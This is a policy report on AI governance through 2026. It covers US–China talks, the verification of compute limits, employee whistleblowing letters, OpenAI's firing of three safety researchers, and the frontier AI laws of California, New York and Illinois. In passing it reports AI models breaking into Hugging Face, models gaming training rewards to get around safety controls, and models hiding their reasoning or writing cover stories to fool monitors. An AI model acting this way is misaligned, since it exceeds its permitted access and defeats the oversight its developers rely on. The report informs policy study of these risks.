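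The US–China arrangement is narrower but involves the two countries that matter most. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council to an "AI" one. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has renamed the whole field, so the American wording does not mean the two countries are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

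Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which reduced the chance of a fatal misunderstanding but removed no missiles. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not an act of war, but the channel would not stop a laboratory from building such a system.

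Governments will not meet the deadline in the Red Lines call. In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, they had no agreement with enforcement mechanisms, and no draft of one had been proposed. Even if Burnham gets everything he wants, the Manchester Compact will be almost a year late.

### Would a rival comply?

The main objection to all these proposals is that a rival would sign and then cheat. Trump told the General Assembly that America was "leading now over China by a lot" and that he would not stifle the industry's growth. The rivalry creates a real strategic problem. If China keeps to a limit, an American company that ignores it gains a larger lead, and if China cheats, an American company that obeys falls behind. China faces the same choice, so each country may keep racing even if both would prefer that neither did.

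The objection has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then built an enormous secret weapons programme. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other country destroy its missiles. People who want an AI treaty hope to model it on the missile treaty.

Verification is easiest for the largest training runs, which need a great deal of hardware. Leading models take about 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds. The developer then needs:

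10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 290,000 chips

The chips for such a model would draw about 400 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. A rival could spot the site from its buildings and power lines, but would need inspectors or trustworthy monitoring equipment to learn what the chips were being used for. If algorithms keep becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year, the same model would need only about 46,000 chips and 65 megawatts two years later, which would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres. An agreement based on counting chips would therefore have to keep lowering its limits, and would become harder to verify the longer governments wait.

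Red lines about behaviour are even harder to verify. Satellite images can't show whether a model deceives its designers, so an inspector would need to test the model itself, and neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other access to its best model. This is partly why the Venice group wanted research on verification.

Another reply is that some limits need little verification, because a government that broke them would mostly endanger itself. The Beijing statement noted that scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear war at the height of the Cold War, when the two sides trusted each other little. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries have little reason to break this promise, even though neither can check that the other is keeping it. Xi similarly said in Washington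 that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

Shared interest is a good basis for agreements to keep AI away from terrorists, and probably for agreements to warn each other about escaped AI systems, but it is a much worse basis for a ban on superintelligence. A government that thinks its own engineers are careful may decide that the benefits of building superintelligence are worth the danger. Even if no government has decided this, each side's suspicion that the other has could be enough to undermine a ban.

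So far the US has refused to join the Paris statement or the UN panel, while China signed the statement and in 2025 proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. This does not show that China would accept inspectors, since signing a statement of principles requires no concessions, but the US has not offered terms that would test whether it would.

Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Burnham's plan needs both the United States and China. If either stays out, other countries could still use the Venice group's market-access idea and bar companies from selling them models that fail common standards. American and Chinese companies would then have a commercial reason to comply, at least for models they want to sell abroad. The ban would not cover models that a company or an army kept for its own use.

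## What have employees of AI companies asked for?

When a company keeps a model for its own use, few people besides its employees know what the model can do. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff warn the public about the risks they see. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, and several of their employers supported them. Two months later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute the company's reasons.

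### What employees know and what they risk

According to Nolan, one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype the company never meant to release. No outside critic could have examined it beforehand. Employees also see how managers react when a safety test goes badly just before a launch. But employees can still miss things. Hugging Face had stopped the break-in days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

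Employees who publicly criticise their company may lose their job, their shares and the goodwill of the few other firms that do similar work. People rarely risk that much to say something they don't believe, whereas executives who call for regulation may be hoping for rules that suit their company. Employees may still be wrong, and some have personal reasons to complain.

On 1 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had resigned from Google after ten years so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He was the first prominent researcher of this period to leave an AI company in order to speak out. He revealed no secrets and said that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and ready to retire, so he had less to lose by speaking out than a researcher at the start of a career.

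### OpenAI's exit agreements and "A Right to Warn"

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Other researchers left that spring without giving reasons, and OpenAI's exit agreements may explain some of their silence.

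OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists revealed the practice.

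William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, was not fully reassured. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he complained that OpenAI had not said whether it might still stop critics from selling their shares. OpenAI was private, so staff could sell shares only when it allowed them to.

Kokotajlo and Saunders were among the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

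- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no withholding of vested pay from critics
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public if they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

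The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies, because it could excuse an employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Saunders gave the example of a company that promises to answer concerns within 30 days. If an employee hears nothing, in his view, she may go to a reporter but should reveal as little as possible. He would not defend an employee who ignored a working process and posted trade secrets online. But until an adequate process existed, the signers wanted to be free to go straight to the public. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate, which a company and a worried employee will often disagree about.

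OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. Saunders would have wanted to know who answered it, since one of his examples of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and has an interest in avoiding embarrassment.

Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which fits the signers' claim that staff feared retaliation, but it also means readers can't judge what those four were in a position to know. The letter asked for the freedom to give warnings later and described no particular incident or model.

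That summer, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what researchers could publish. If he was right, outsiders were missing research findings as well as former employees' opinions.

### Dangers that no law forbids

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law, so they offer the least protection to people who report dangers that lawmakers have barely regulated. An engineer who reveals that a carmaker faked its emissions tests is protected, because faking them is illegal. In 2024, no federal law required AI companies to test whether their models could help people make biological weapons, so a researcher who discovered that a company had skipped its tests might have had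 no violation to report.

Employees had stronger grounds for complaint when a company might have broken an existing law. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees joined an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. The signers objected to a plan to end the nonprofit parent's control of OpenAI's business. According to Fortune, they argued that this would violate a legal duty to the public, as the nonprofit's beneficiaries. In May, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control.

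Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would protect an employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee punished for such a report could complain to the Labor Department and later sue. Employees who won could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, and no employment contract could remove these rights.

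The bill would not put all of "A Right to Warn" into law. It covers reports to the government or within the company, but not to a journalist or an outside safety tester. An employee would also need evidence of a specific danger, so a general feeling that the company is moving too fast would not be enough.

Congress had still not passed such a law in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to strengthen the proposals under discussion. California's 2025 safety law, SB 53, already protected some AI workers. It succeeded a bill that more than 100 AI company employees had supported in a 2024 letter.

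Even under a good law, retaliation can be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may decide that objecting is too risky either way.

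Employees who resign avoid some of these difficulties, since they don't need to prove anything in court. In September 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to unnamed sources, an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

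### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest employee appeal came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its signers warned that leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research. They said progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results, so the world might need more time. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

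The signers did not list the tools. A technical tool might check how much computing power a rival is using for AI research, and a political one might be an agreement on who decides when to slow down. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signers had not asked anyone to slow down yet. Some coverage reported that they had, including ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a reprinted CNN report.

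The statement had 1,134 signatures at its launch, 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, Axios reported. Amodei signed it, as did three chief scientists: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta and John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7.

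Signing was therefore much safer than signing "A Right to Warn" had been. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, so their signatures are weak evidence of how strongly they felt. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) published as *Pacing the Frontier*. They included people at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had endorsed the text. Perhaps they worried about strangers online or future employers.

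The signers also disagreed about what they wanted. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

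Some readers cared more about the agreement between rivals than about the text. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that consensus in an industry full of bitter rivalries was a warning to take seriously. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought the letter read almost like "a call for help". Others suspected a commercial motive or feared that international controls would lead to tyranny.

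Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI, thought the signers had been too timid. The signers began by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this was not guaranteed. Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous. A politician could take it to mean more break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity.

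The blogger thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous on purpose but defended it, because blunter language would have cost signatures.

### How representative are the signers?

On the first evening, signers made up about 4% of the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division. The workforce figures come from LinkedIn, where people list their own jobs, and they include recruiters and sales staff who have no special knowledge of AI risk. The estimate for Google is especially doubtful because it seems to compare signers from across the company, including its cloud business, with the staff of the AI division alone.

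The number of signers from OpenAI grew from 330 at launch to 394 by October, which was still less than 4% of its staff. Anthropic supplied 47% of the launch-day signers, though it had only about half as many employees as OpenAI. Employees who did not sign did not necessarily disagree with the letter. Some probably never saw it, and others may avoid petitions on principle.

Part of this gap may exist because worried researchers have changed companies. Leike now works at Anthropic, as does Daniel Ziegler, who signed "A Right to Warn" as a former OpenAI employee, and both signed the 2026 letter. If critics leave a company, the share of its staff who sign the next appeal can fall even if nobody has become less worried.

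An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff would show much better how common these views are. The list of signatories is stronger evidence about senior researchers. The chief scientists who signed the letter direct the work it describes, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood how close that work is to being automated. They could still be wrong about where it will lead, or hope that a government scheme will restrain their competitors.

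### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang had worked on safety cases and, according to the three researchers, coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

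OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It later told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

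The researchers gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in speech but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
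- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning and catch dangerous plans. He said that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that the three lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's short-term interests.

All three denied leaking information to the press about a less monitorable OpenAI model.

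Both sides could be partly right. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. Korbak and his managers could have disagreed in good faith about whether sharing something was part of his job or a breach. OpenAI may have legal reasons for keeping the details private, but without those details, outsiders can't judge whether it applied its rules fairly.

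Whatever OpenAI's motives, employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong will probably tell outside testers less. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit METR's access. They asked the company to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and to write rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups.

Later in October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Grassley's bill would probably not have covered Korbak's conversations with METR, because METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI.

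### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

By late November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases this on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that the models were much more capable than any on the market and that researchers had struggled to contain them in tests.

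The sources described two technical problems. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety controls. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a harmless cover story. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Balesni works on monitorability, which is one of the few ways to notice such a trick.

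Employees disagreed about the remedy. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. A third option was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with their help. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

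OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The report does not show how many employees share these doubts. "Many" could mean fifty people or several thousand, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than others do. Its sources also include people outside the two companies. But employees who own shares had little to gain by exaggerating, since their shares would be worth less if their company couldn't release its best models. The sources' account also fits Pachocki's public statements that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is fragile and getting worse.

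Anthropic's objection to internal-only use is strong. The prototype that helped break into Hugging Face was already an internal model, and keeping it off the market did not prevent the break-in. Customers and independent researchers also find many of a model's faults after its release. If companies stop releasing their strongest models, almost the only people able to find those faults will be employees and any evaluators the companies let in, and the public will depend even more on those people being free to report what they find.

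## How did the appeals shape state laws in California and New York?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mostly on disclosure. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53.

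### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps to draft a bill and campaigns for it. The centre's one-sentence statement of 2023 had named no remedies, but a bill has to, and the statement's signers split over this one. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while OpenAI and Google, whose AI chiefs had signed the statement, opposed it.

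The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

Before training such a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a plan for testing it and managing its risks. The developer would then have to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not release it or put it to most uses inside the company if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026 an outside auditor would check each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state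 attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

Even so, SB 1047 was weaker than the licensing system that Altman and others had asked the US Senate for in 2023. A developer would judge the risk itself and would not need permission to proceed, though the attorney general could sue it if it had been careless.

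### The letters for and against

In August 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047. They called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it created no licensing system. In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign it, though several of their employers disagreed. The employees wrote that companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Musk also supported the bill but said it was a tough call.

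OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should make such rules, and that SB 1047 could slow progress and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kokotajlo and Saunders, the former OpenAI employees, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was now opposing an actual bill. OpenAI's argument for a federal law was less persuasive because Congress was not close to passing one. Meta and Google also opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

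The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up's investors included Andreessen Horowitz. She argued in Fortune that a developer cannot predict every use of its model, so the threat of liability would discourage companies from releasing open models, which universities depend on. She also objected to the shutdown rule, because nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The final text resolved only this second objection, by requiring a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. A developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model would not cause a critical harm, and it is hard to see how a company could do this for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

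Anthropic offered in July to support SB 1047 if Wiener changed it. The company wanted the state to punish developers mainly for harm, and not for failing to follow prescribed practices beforehand. It also wanted to remove a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a rule on uniform prices for computing power. Wiener made many of these changes in August:

- The attorney general could seek penalties from a developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.
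- A nine-member board within an existing agency replaced the new regulator.
- Courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the quality of its safety plan.
- The pricing rule disappeared. The final bill's numbering still jumps from section 22604 to section 22606.

Amodei, whose company had obtained the most changes to the bill, then gave it faint support. He wrote to Newsom that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

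### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also thought the bill too strict, because it applied the same standards to a large model's most basic functions as to its use in critical decisions or with sensitive data.

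TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported Wiener's complaint that Newsom criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible if a law regulates risky uses of AI instead of large models, as IBM had proposed to the US Senate. But Senator Hirono had pointed out in 2023 that this approach suits general-purpose models badly.

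Newsom vetoed the bill, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts including Li would help the state develop workable guardrails.

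### The working group's report

Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. Developers likewise know the most about the risks of their products, so the group wanted the law to make them share what they know.

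Wiener turned many of the group's recommendations into SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), matches parts of the bill to passages in the report. The table compares six of the group's main points with the law.

| Working group's advice | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Make developers disclose risks and how they reduce them | Requires a published safety framework, and a report with each new model |
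| Make developers report incidents, and let users report them too | Does both |
| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Does so, but mainly for employees who work on serious risks |
| Have independent experts evaluate safety | Requires a large developer to disclose how far outsiders were involved, but not to involve any |
| Let the definition of a covered model change with the technology | Lets a state department recommend changes, which need a new law |
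| Avoid general thresholds based on company size | Applies most duties only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |

Cost and political resistance seem to explain the gaps in this table better than expert advice does. The group's report supported independent evaluation, and the bill required audits until a few weeks before it passed. The revenue threshold conflicts with the group's warning that small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build powerful models. It also conflicts with Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, because SB 53 kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and added a test of company size. It therefore leaves out small, specialised models at least as thoroughly as the bill he vetoed. He probably signed SB 53 because it required much less of companies and because his own experts had made such a law easier to support.

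### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection from the vetoed bill, along with a plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped:

- the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models
- the duty to be able to shut a model down
- yearly audits
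- checks on customers of large computing clusters
- the board that would have approved new rules
- the attorney general's power to sue for damages

SB 53 also added a requirement that large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Outsiders had almost no other way to learn about such models, but the summaries are confidential, and the office cannot order a company to stop using a model.

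A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework. Lawmakers noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The law makes those commitments enforceable but does not set a minimum standard. A company can weaken its commitments as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable if lawmakers later use what they learn to set standards. Otherwise, the most careful companies will have the strictest legal duties because they promised the most.

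Anthropic supported SB 53 early in September. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, the company praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said it would formalise what Anthropic and many of its rivals already did. The law would therefore require little change from Anthropic. But the company also argued that, without a legal duty, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The pause letter had made the same argument about competitive pressure in 2023, in support of a much larger request.

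Business groups continued to resist the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it outright, while CalChamber and two industry associations asked for changes, saying a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. By then lawmakers had made more than a dozen concessions to opponents. They had cut the maximum fine from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and narrowed the definition of a safety incident.

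SB 53's narrower definition of a reportable incident mattered within a year. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that did something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might well have qualified. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if somebody is injured or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, which injured nobody.

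### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

State senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and New York's legislature passed it in June. This version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to report incidents within 72 hours and defined incidents broadly. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have limited fines to 10% and 30% of a model's computing cost, which comes to the same amounts for a model at its $100 million threshold.

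New York lawmakers had already removed whistleblower protections from an earlier draft. The bill they passed in June also contained no audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the state passed one and then removed it during negotiations with "heavy industry influence", but any such requirement must have been removed before the vote.

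The campaign against the bill then moved to the governor's office. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*, the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. This was only partly true. The act covered harm caused by another person only if the developer had contributed substantially to it, could have foreseen it and could reasonably have prevented it. Private citizens could not sue under the act.

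According to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025), Hochul proposed scaling back the bill after lobbying from the technology industry. She signed the June version on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it in the new year. In a memorandum, she complained that that version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments became law on 27 March 2026.

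The amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repealed the entire June text and replaced it with one that copies much of SB 53 word for word. The new text dropped the ban on dangerous releases, cut the maximum fines by 90%, and replaced the broad definition of an incident with California's narrow one.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added some powers that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme at the companies' expense and may require further disclosures. A large developer must register with the office before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. Registration somewhat resembles the licensing that witnesses proposed in 2023, but the law doesn't let the office refuse a registration because a model is dangerous.

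The table compares the two Californian texts with the final RAISE Act.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing to train | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
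| Safety plan | Published before training, and good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Published, and the developer must follow it | As in SB 53, but in more detail |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
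| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious risks | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing used in training, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties differ in their triggers as well as their size. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing could have paid up to $100 million for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Under the two enacted laws, a company can be fined for a missing document even if no harm or threat results. Both laws set these fines only for companies above the revenue threshold, so a well-funded start-up with a frontier model and few customers must report serious incidents but faces no such fine if it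 doesn't.

### Which changes trace to a named appeal?

Anthropic's letter of July 2024 had the clearest influence on any of these texts. It requested specific changes, and many of them appeared in the bill within a month. These changes mostly made the bill milder, and Wiener credited the company when he announced them.

The letter by Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig asked California to pass an existing bill, and no clause can be traced to the letter. The bill's margin in the legislature does not suggest that their support was decisive there. Their support may have made the veto harder to defend, and Newsom's concession that the state must not wait for a catastrophe is close to their view. But he did not mention them. He did mention Wiener, who had been making the same argument all year. The employees' letter also failed to change Newsom's mind.

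It is less clear that the appeals shaped the whistleblower rules. SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law, a gap in protection that the signers of "A Right to Warn" had complained about. But Wiener's first bill contained whistleblower protection months before their letter appeared, and the Assembly committee credits the working group with the idea of covering dangers that don't involve breaking the law. The letter probably helped make the problem familiar, but this is hard to prove.

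SB 1047's compute threshold comes from President Biden's executive order, and Altman had suggested the method to the Senate before that. Several witnesses had also asked for independent audits, and Russell for a kill switch, so the bill at least drew on ideas that scientists and executives had put before Congress. The audit and kill switch requirements did not become law.

The cuts are harder to attribute to particular opponents. The committee's analysis says that lawmakers narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns" but does not match each cut to an opponent. New York's law became weaker after lobbying and demands from Governor Hochul. That order suggests the lobbying may have had an effect, but Hochul said she wanted clarity, and she could also point to the advantage of having the same rules as California. The record does show that organised companies had several chances to weaken each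 bill after its supporters had finished writing letters.

### Illinois brings back the audit

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Illinois followed it and went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require such audits. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, so companies will find it harder to exaggerate their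 compliance.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the industry's campaign against the Illinois bill. OpenAI had written a letter opposing SB 1047, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' similar laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". This may reflect a change in the laws more than a change in OpenAI's views, since the laws of 2025 and 2026 require much less of the company than SB 1047 would have.

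Legislators have introduced related bills in Massachusetts and Michigan. The Michigan bill, by Republican Sarah Lightner, would also require outside audits, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Any of these laws could lose its force if Congress overrides state rules on AI. Opponents have also spent heavily against Bores, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors.

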